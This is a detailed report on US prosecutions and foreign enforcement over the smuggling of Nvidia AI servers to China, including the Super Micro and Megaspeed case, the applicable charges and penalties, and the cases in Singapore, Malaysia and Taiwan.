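An agreement to deceive BIS inspectors can be enough for a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, even if no one cheats the government out of money. Willy Sun, a contractor in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty to this charge and to conspiracies to smuggle goods and violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

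Wire fraud is a less obvious charge, because a smuggler usually pays the manufacturer in full. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that someone who lies about something important to secure a deal can commit fraud without intending to cause financial loss. A false end-user statement to a server maker could be such a lie.

Prosecutors have used the charge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud in other export schemes. Gregory Muñoz received 18 months in prison for that offense after helping to obtain laboratory products for illegal export to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Company Insider Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*. His co-conspirator Pen Yu received three years and seven months, which the court later cut to two and a half years.

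A money laundering charge is useful when the buyer pays from abroad. Sending money from China to the United States to pay for a smuggling operation can be enough to support the charge, even if the money did not come from a crime.

Long lists of charges can greatly overstate the likely punishment. In the Florida case against four people accused of sending chips to China, Hon Ning Ho faced 18 counts with maximum terms totaling 330 years. Judges usually start from sentencing guidelines and often let terms for related counts run at the same time. The sentences for Muñoz and Yu are a better guide to what courts may do, though their goods were very different.

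Prosecutors can also revise an indictment before trial, as they did in the Super Micro case on 8 December 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026).

### Fines, forfeiture and export bans

ECRA allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each wilful violation. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Adjustments for inflation had raised the $300,000 figure to $374,474 by 2025.

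For AI servers, the second figure nearly always matters more. Prosecutors valued the 27 servers in the EarthMade order at $7.6 million, so the civil maximum for a sale of that size would be $15.2 million. Criminal fines can also exceed $1 million, because a general federal law allows fines of up to twice the gain or loss from a crime.

According to the U.S. Code, a person convicted of violating ECRA's export controls must forfeit the goods, any property used in the crime and the gross proceeds, in addition to paying any fine. A reseller who buys servers for $7 million and sells them for $7.6 million could therefore have to forfeit the full $7.6 million, not just the $600,000 made before other costs.

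BIS can also stop a company from exporting by issuing a temporary denial order, without warning, to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. Other companies generally may not supply the denied company with goods covered by the EAR or help it export them, which could hurt a server dealer more than a fine.

BIS can bar anyone convicted of smuggling, conspiracy or an ECRA violation from exporting anything for up to ten years. A defendant therefore cannot avoid the ban by pleading guilty to smuggling instead of an ECRA violation.

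### Voluntary disclosure and time limits

A company that discovers its own violation can report it before the government finds out. In the most serious civil cases, reporting halves the maximum starting penalty under BIS's guidelines. For the $7.6 million order, that maximum would fall from $15.2 million to $7.6 million. If a company chooses not to report a significant violation, BIS can treat that as an aggravating factor.

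The Justice Department has its own policy on self-reporting, and a report to BIS alone may not earn credit with prosecutors. A company that reports promptly, cooperates and fixes the problem has a good chance of avoiding prosecution. In 2024 the department declined to charge MilliporeSigma, Muñoz's employer, after the company reported his scheme.

Disclosing a violation can still be risky, because the government might never have found it otherwise. But a large company cannot rely on its employees to stay silent when sales, shipping and finance staff have all seen the documents. The proposed rewards for informants would make delaying disclosure riskier.

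ECRA has no time limit of its own, so the general federal limit of five years applies to both civil penalties and prosecutions. The earliest violations of the chip controls, from October 2022, can therefore be charged until October 2027. For a conspiracy, the period generally starts with the last act that furthered it. A court can suspend the limit for up to three years while prosecutors seek evidence from another country, which is likely to be useful in cases involving bank accounts in Malaysia or Singapore.

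Sanctions cases, which usually rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, have a longer time limit. Congress extended the limit for violations of that act to ten years in 2024 but did not extend the one for ECRA violations at the same time. The act's maximum civil penalty is similar to ECRA's. OpenJurist's copy of the statute lists it as $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction.

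### The Houston, Florida and Los Angeles cases

Three earlier prosecutions have reached different stages. Operation Gatekeeper is the government's name for the Houston investigation into Hao Global and related defendants.

| Case and defendants | Chips | Value | Pleas | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper: Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | More than 7,000 H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | At least $160 million | Guilty, October 2025 | Court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026 |
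| Gatekeeper: Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong | H100s and H200s | Part of the same alleged trade | Not guilty | Judge postponed the trial in June 2026 |
| Florida: Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen | 400 A100s exported; attempts involving 50 H200s and ten computers with H100s | $3.89 million in payments from China | One Tampa defendant guilty | Plea reported on 8 December 2026 |
| ALX Solutions: Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | Included H100s | Millions of dollars | None at the first hearing | Court set arraignment for 11 September 2025 |

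EconoTimes counted judgments as well as guilty pleas in its review of five chip cases but gave no prison terms.

The clearest admission came from Hsu and his company, who pleaded guilty to smuggling and "unlawful export activities", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* gives the maximum terms as ten years for smuggling and five for the export charge. An ECRA violation carries up to 20 years, so the export charge was probably for making a false export filing. Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could reduce his sentence.

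Payment records show how Hsu financed at least one order. A company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit, according to court documents cited by The Wire China. The $55.6 million order was for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the GPUs, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, or about $23,200 per GPU. That is close to the average of $22,900 for the whole scheme, based on CyberScoop's figure of 7,000 GPUs, so the government's totals for chips and dollars are consistent.

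Hsu's plea does not prove the case against Yuan or Gong. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Yuan helped invent a story for officials who had detained some of the goods. The department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong charges conspiracy and smuggling but not an ECRA violation. This may be because workers allegedly disguised the chips in American warehouses, which fits the smuggling law well. Hsu could be an important witness, but the defence can argue that he is blaming others to get a shorter sentence.

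In the Florida case, prosecutors allege four exports or attempted exports through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. The first two delivered 400 A100s, and agents stopped the other two, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a real estate agency that allegedly served as a front. Raymond, who owned an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied GPUs.

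The number of counts reflects these roles. Ho faced 18, Raymond 12, and Li and Chen four each. Prosecutors also sought forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

A Tampa man who used the fake estate agency to smuggle chips has pleaded guilty to export violations, according to *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026). The description fits Ho better than Chen, the other defendant who lived in Tampa, because Ho was one of the agency's owners. Another defendant could still argue that he did not know where the chips were going or that they needed a licence.

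The ALX case began with a complaint covering October 2022 to July 2025, nearly the whole period since the controls started. The shipments included H100s, according to court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that prosecutors had charged Geng and Yang under ECRA and that a magistrate judge had ordered Geng's release on a $250,000 bond. The payments and phone messages are still allegations.

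### The largest corporate settlements

The biggest recent penalties under the EAR have come from large technology companies that sold other kinds of goods.

| Company | Date | Penalty | Goods and customer | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | April 2023 | $300 million | Hard drives for Huawei | Civil |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | About $252 million | Chipmaking equipment for SMIC, a Chinese foundry | Civil |
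| Cadence | July 2025 | $140 million in total | Chip design tools for a Chinese military university | Guilty plea and civil settlement |

All three customers were on the Entity List. Seagate had sold Huawei more than seven million drives, worth about $1.1 billion. Its penalty was roughly 27 per cent of the value of those sales, although BIS could have sought twice that value. Applied Materials paid the maximum, about twice the value of its shipments, which went through its Korean subsidiary.

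These settlements show why BIS often prefers a civil case against a large company. It can collect hundreds of millions of dollars without proving that any executive intended to break the law. A civil penalty would achieve little against a company with few assets, such as Hao Global. Prison and the seizure of goods are more useful against a small smuggling company, especially if its owner can close it and start another.

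### How the main defences have fared

A defendant who denies acting wilfully can admit much of the paper trail and dispute only what it means. The defence in the Gatekeeper case tried to support such a denial by citing President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Trump announced the decision in December 2025, hours after the Justice Department published the charges.

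In June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House records about the change. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the defence thought the records might help prove a client's innocence. Prosecutors replied that the alleged shipments were unlicensed when they took place.

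Hoyt soon withdrew the order but delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Prosecutors have the better legal argument, because a policy announced in December could not license chips exported months earlier. The defendants also could not have relied on private White House papers they had never seen. A jury may still wonder how dangerous the exports were if the government later approved sales of the same chip. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors might need a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain the rules to jurors.

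A chip's classification is hard to dispute when its maker publishes the necessary figures. Of the chips in these cases, the A100 is the closest to the limit. Nvidia rates it at 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, only 4 per cent above the threshold of 4,800.

The defence has worked when it was harder to tell that a product was controlled. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a federal appeals court overturned a conviction for trying to export riflescopes without a licence. The government had relied on an unpublished decision that the scopes were controlled, and it had too little evidence that the defendant knew he needed a licence. The case was brought under the arms export law, but a foundry accused over a customer's secret chip design could make a similar argument.

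Companies have had less success arguing that a rule was unclear. Seagate said it had believed its sales to Huawei were lawful. The dispute was over how the foreign direct product rule applied to its drives. Its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate still paid $300 million, because an honest mistake about the law is not a defence to BIS's ordinary civil charge.

In a criminal case, the same uncertainty could prevent prosecutors from proving wilfulness. It would help a defendant most in a prosecution over chips that a Chinese company rented before November 2026, since BIS had twice advised that computing services were outside the EAR. The argument would be much less convincing from someone who shipped H100s to China under a false label.

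Defendants can also ask a judge to exclude evidence, and the court excluded evidence in one of the five cases EconoTimes reviewed. Losing a phone's messages could especially hurt the prosecution if they were its main proof of what the defendant knew.

One problem in prosecuting conduct abroad is whether US law applies. In 2016 a New York judge refused to dismiss sanctions charges against Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader who argued that the law did not cover his conduct overseas. Zarrab later pleaded guilty. His case involved payments through American banks, and many chip cases have similar links to the United States, such as an American seller. It would be harder to show that US law applies to a resale in Johor of a server made in Taiwan, with no American participant or payment, although ECRA expressly covers reexports and in-country transfers.

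The second problem is getting the defendant to court. The Florida and ALX defendants lived in the United States, so agents could arrest them there. Steven Chang, a defendant in the Super Micro case, lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Federal courts generally cannot start a criminal trial without the defendant, but BIS can cut off a foreign company's access to American goods without arresting anyone.

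## The Super Micro and Megaspeed case

The largest chip prosecution by alleged value is *United States v. Liaw*, in the federal court in Manhattan. It has had four defendants:

| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
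| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Owner of a Chinese electronics company | Fugitive, probably in China |

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, Nvidia or Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company for which Shao allegedly bought servers. Sun has admitted conspiring to divert servers, but most of the details below are still allegations.

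### A pass-through buyer, 2023 to May 2025

The alleged scheme began around October 2023. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allegedly had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the department calls "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them for China. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips.

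Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department's March 2026 announcement gives a diversion figure of at least $510 million, which covers only late April to mid-May 2025, though news reports often describe all the servers as diverted. At the price per server in the EarthMade order, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 GPUs if each server had eight. The real number could be lower, because servers with B200s cost more.

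Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, which may explain the rush. The defence could also cite the deadline, since honest buyers in Southeast Asia had a reason to order before it too.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing possible diversion. Megaspeed and Company-1 are probably different companies, because Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025, but Company-1 was still receiving large orders that spring.

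### Pressure on compliance staff

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the first indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for the servers. Liaw pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

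During one audit, Sun allegedly sent an auditor photos and videos of fake servers. The auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, Scannell reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*.

BIS recommends asking whether a buyer's data centre can run the servers, but a buyer can answer with a false lease. Compliance staff would have been more likely to catch the lie if they had contacted the building's operator themselves.

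### Megaspeed loses its suppliers, February to July 2025

Liaw allegedly looked for another way to supply Megaspeed because Super Micro had put the company on hold. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which its newsroom produced with AI tools, gives details from the newest indictment. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance checks. Liaw then asked Sun to use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Around 1 April, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business".

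The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records in May, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June. BIS agents also inspected a site in Singapore that month with local law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation, EconoTimes reports.

A no-sale list stops direct sales to a listed company, but that company can still get chips if someone else orders the servers. In July, Liaw allegedly told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for new servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" If the message is genuine, Liaw was still trying to sell to Shao a month after Nvidia cut off Megaspeed.

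### Dummy servers, August to December 2025

Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had put non-working dummy servers in the warehouse. The defendants allegedly used thousands of these dummies during the scheme.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December. Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies again beforehand, according to the US Department of Justice. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment, as reported by AsiaOne.

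Checking serial numbers would therefore not have exposed the dummies, but switching on a few machines could have. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, a sample of five would include at least one dummy about 97 per cent of the time.

### The first indictment and Sun's plea, March to October 2026

Prosecutors unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026, and agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California the same day. Liaw was soon out on bail. The indictment charged him, Chang and Sun with three conspiracies: to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

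On 8 October, Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors to all three charges and a fourth count involving obstruction of justice, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The plea establishes his guilt on those counts but does not confirm every detail in the indictment. Prosecutors generally cannot use one defendant's plea to prove to a jury that another is guilty, so they would need Sun's testimony or other evidence against Liaw.

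The court is due to sentence Sun in September 2027. Courts often delay sentencing while a defendant helps prosecutors, but neither Constantin nor AsiaOne reports that Sun has agreed to testify. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) attributes the delay to a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might matter to Liaw's defence. If those dates hold, Sun could testify before he learns his sentence, and Liaw's lawyers could use that timing to question Sun's honesty.

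### Shao and the December indictment

On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It adds Shao and charges him, Liaw and Chang with the same three conspiracies. In its announcement, the Department of Justice alleged that the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, among others.

Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. His electronics company is affiliated with Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to the indictment cited in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The Justice Department also says one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, as The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports. He allegedly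 used his companies to hide the real customers, including a conglomerate with military ties.

Prosecutors do not have to prove a military connection to win a conviction on these counts, but evidence of one could influence a jury or lead to a longer sentence.

Prosecutors allege that Megaspeed helps divert Nvidia technology while it "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services", Gulf News reports. They have not charged Megaspeed, so it cannot answer the allegation as a defendant.

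### What the allegations would prove

All three charges are for conspiracy, so prosecutors must prove that the defendants agreed to break the law, but not that each defendant took part in every shipment.

| What prosecutors need to show | Main allegations | What the defence can contest |
|---|---|---|
| The servers were controlled | They contained H100s, H200s and B200s | Which orders contained those chips |
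| The servers were meant for China | Messages about delivery locations in China; repacking in unmarked boxes | How many went there, and who knew |
| The goods were to leave the United States unlawfully (smuggling count) | Super Micro assembled many of the servers there | Whether China was already the destination when they left |
| Nobody had a licence | Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had one for China | Very little |
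| The defendants agreed on a plan | Orders through Company-1; the proposed order through a Japanese company; encrypted messages | Whether the messages show a criminal plan or ordinary selling |
| They acted wilfully | False end-user documents, false leases and dummy servers | Whether each defendant knew about the deception and the licence requirement |
| They planned to deceive the government (fraud count) | Dummy servers and false statements at the December 2025 inspection | Whether Liaw knew about the inspection plan |

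The dummy servers are strong evidence that somebody was hiding a diversion, because an honest company has no reason to put real serial numbers on fake machines. They are weaker evidence against Liaw, because the published surveillance images show Sun and another broker. Prosecutors will need messages or testimony to connect Liaw with the plan.

The message about the Japanese company is more useful against Liaw because he allegedly wrote it himself. It suggests he knew about Super Micro's block on Megaspeed and tried to get around it. But breaking a company rule does not necessarily break export law. In spring 2025, shipping to Singapore did not in itself require a licence, though a Chinese parent company or a plan to send the servers on to China would have made one necessary. The defence could argue that Liaw was trying to save a large sale in Singapore and did not know about any onward shipment.

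Liaw's other published messages are easier to explain, since a salesman might thank any customer for "big business" or urge one to order early. He also sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 New York Times headline about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. The screenshot could help show what Liaw knew by the December inspection, but he sent it months after the $510 million in alleged diversions.

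Prosecutors also allege that payments for the servers passed through New York banks, which helps explain why the case is in Manhattan. They could also point to those payments if a defendant argues that the conduct took place too far outside the United States.

A conviction of Liaw would not settle the case against Chang or Shao. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or mainland China, so both men may be able to avoid trial by staying at home.

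### Super Micro's and Megaspeed's accounts

When the first charges became public, Super Micro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw then left the board. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the company had been deceived. Its independent directors opened an investigation into the alleged conduct and the company's export compliance. In August, Super Micro said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. In December, it blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

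The allegations partly support Super Micro, because the use of false leases and dummy servers to deceive its compliance staff suggests that they were not willing participants. But Liaw was a founder, director and senior vice president, and Super Micro received the money from Company-1's orders. An American company can be criminally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit. BIS could also seek a civil penalty, which requires no proof of intent.

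In November 2026, Megaspeed said it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and had procedures for following US export controls. It has also said it is conducting an internal investigation. It did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the December indictment.

### Nvidia's position and Huang's testimony

Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. It has told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report will be late, because it is examining possible export violations and reviewing its disclosures after the congressional hearings.

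Jensen Huang told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. He also admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. The two statements are consistent, because he could believe that smuggling was happening without having evidence against Megaspeed. The indictment, unsealed the following week, makes the claim against Megaspeed much harder for Nvidia to dismiss, but it does not show what evidence Nvidia had when Huang testified.

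Huang also told the committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The alleged Company-1 route fits that description. Nvidia supplied Super Micro, which sold servers to Company-1, and Company-1 sent them on to buyers in China.

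The argument is less convincing for Megaspeed, because Nvidia had reviewed it directly as a prospective customer. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or clear ownership had raised no serious concerns during that review, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). If the review came after the headquarters test began in October 2023, Nvidia should have withheld approval until it knew who owned the company.

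According to the official timeline, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list shortly after the Commerce Department requested records. Huang's explanation, according to a Fortune headline that Oreskovic links to, was that Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Both may have contributed. If Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia see its equipment, Nvidia had good grounds to stop selling even without the government's request.

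Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. He testified that it continued after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list. Such a relationship could weaken Nvidia's safeguards because employees may hesitate to question a customer whose executive is close to their own chief executive. Nvidia did eventually list Megaspeed, but that does not show whether the relationship affected earlier decisions. Prosecutors have charged neither of them. The indictment does not accuse Alice Huang of wrongdoing, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

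### How officials handled the inquiry

In November 2026, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for records about the Megaspeed inquiry. They wanted to know whether Nvidia had contacted investigators, and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or transferred it to the Justice Department. They gave him until 1 December to reply.

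The Commerce and Justice departments had given a partial answer in their joint statement. By their account, the inquiry continued after the June 2025 inspection in Singapore, with the Justice Department taking the lead. The December indictment also makes it hard to argue that officials buried the case. Neither the joint statement nor the indictment settles whether Nvidia tried to influence the investigation. The Justice Department's statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

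Criticism of the speed is more justified. About 18 months passed between the Singapore inspection and the first charges describing Megaspeed's role. Some delay is normal when investigators need private messages and records from several countries. But the Commerce Department had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia did not cut it off until June 2025. An earlier warning to Nvidia and the server makers might have stopped some sales, though it could also have led the suspects to destroy evidence or change suppliers.

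## Enforcement in Singapore, Malaysia and other transit countries

When BIS agents checked Megaspeed's site in Singapore in June 2025, the visit was voluntary and local officers took part. American agents cannot raid a warehouse or arrest a suspect in another country on their own authority. Local officers can act for them, but they generally need grounds under local law, and breaking a US export rule may not be enough.

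### What a transit country can charge

Many governments base their export controls on lists agreed in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. The United States set its AI chip thresholds on its own, so a country can follow the agreed lists and still have no law against selling a GB300 to a Chinese company without a US licence.

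K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, told parliament in April 2026 that the government "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). He also said that companies in Singapore should take other countries' controls into account, and that the government does not condone using a link with Singapore to get around them. Malaysia's trade ministry similarly said in March 2025 that Malaysia honours multilaterally agreed trade rules and was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment*.

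Smugglers usually have to lie to someone, though, and prosecutors can charge the lie:

| Conduct | Possible local offence |
|---|---|
| Telling a supplier that the buyer will use servers it plans to resell | Fraud |
| Giving customs a false final destination | False declaration |
| Buying servers that the seller obtained by fraud, with reason to suspect it | Money laundering |
| Faking inspection records to get servers exported | Forgery |
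| Selling openly to a Chinese-owned neighbour, with no false statement | Possibly none |

Singapore also prosecutes false declarations about goods other than chips. In June 2026 it charged three companies and three people with falsely declaring the origin of mattresses, apparently to avoid American import duties, according to Singapore Customs' *Three Companies and Three Individuals Charged Over Alleged Scheme* (2026).

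### Singapore's fraud prosecution

The Singapore server case began with an anonymous tip. Police carried out raids on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records the minister saying that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to Singapore companies, which sent them on to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there and said only that they might contain Nvidia chips. Police have since charged two more people and six companies.

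| Defendant | Role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Key officer of the Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Key officer of the Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer of Aperia International | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 others, including fraudulent trading |
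| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 linked to money laundering |

Police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Li separately told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out, and that the company employed him. Police say both statements were false.

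The charges against Shi concern 917 Aperia servers that Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly bought from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At the price per server in the EarthMade order, they would be worth about US$258 million. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. If a court accepts this theory, Singapore can prosecute the next buyer in a chain without proving that anyone broke an export rule.

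Prosecutors can compare what Aperia told its suppliers with its resale of the servers, without having to show that any server reached China. The 41 sales to two companies would make it hard for the defence to argue that Aperia meant to use the machines and later changed its plans. A conviction would not prove smuggling to China, so it would not by itself justify adding the 917 servers to estimates of that trade.

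Police say Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million (about US$42 million), which they have barred him from selling. They have also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as an ECRA violation.

None of this has been tested at trial. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026, according to The Standard's *AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges*, and police did not charge Shi until 13 November.

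### Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed

Police and customs officers in Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, as part of the same wider inquiry into false statements about servers. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The fullest account is the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

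The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, but Singapore's government says it first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS visit. Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, the same day and took her passport.

Eight months later they gave it back. Police and state lawyers had concluded there was too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning. She left on 26 February 2026. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said there had been "no basis for further prosecution".

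Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. None of the six has been in the country since the inquiry began.

The ministry partly blames a lack of American help. It says Super Micro gave police "limited cooperation". It also says officials asked US authorities in July 2025 to intervene and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. They received little in return. Super Micro replied that it had engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been its customer (Prior, 2026, *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims*).

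The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can answer every request and still hand over very little. Super Micro could also hold useful records even if it never sold to Megaspeed, because other companies bought the servers police were trying to trace.

### Malaysia's permit for American AI chips

Malaysia went further than Singapore by creating its own control. Since 14 July 2025, anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has needed a Strategic Trade Permit. The trade ministry (MITI)'s *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) bases the requirement on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. Section 12 requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect,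 that the goods are for misuse or a "restricted activity".

Malaysia's announcement covers "all exports" of these chips, but section 12, on which it relies, depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. The act defines restricted activities mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction, so a defendant who sent servers to a commercial AI company in Shenzhen could argue that section 12 did not apply. Malaysia could settle the question by adding the chips to its control list, which the ministry said it was considering.

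Even so, Malaysian investigators can ask who applied for a permit to export a shipment. They could do this for the Gigabyte rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai if it went there from Malaysia, because Gigabyte shipped it to Malaysia in late 2025, after the permit requirement began. The requirement would not help with a sale between two companies in Johor, or with chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers remotely.

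Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion since April 2025, with help from customs, the tax authority and the central bank. Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail called the inquiry "very complex" in The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), and after 19 months he had no charges to report. The trade ministry said in November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix. It was still checking with customs whether either company had sent imported chips abroad, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

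### Taiwan and Thailand

Taiwan has brought the clearest criminal case over Blackwell chips outside the United States, involving 130 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *Five Checks for Transit Trade in AI Servers* that prosecutors in the port city of Keelung searched 12 sites in May 2026 and indicted nine people on 24 August. According to Prior, the defendants allegedly used forged data centre inspection records to get the servers cleared for export, and 74 had reached China before customs officers stopped the rest. If each server had eight GPUs, about 590 GPUs reached China.

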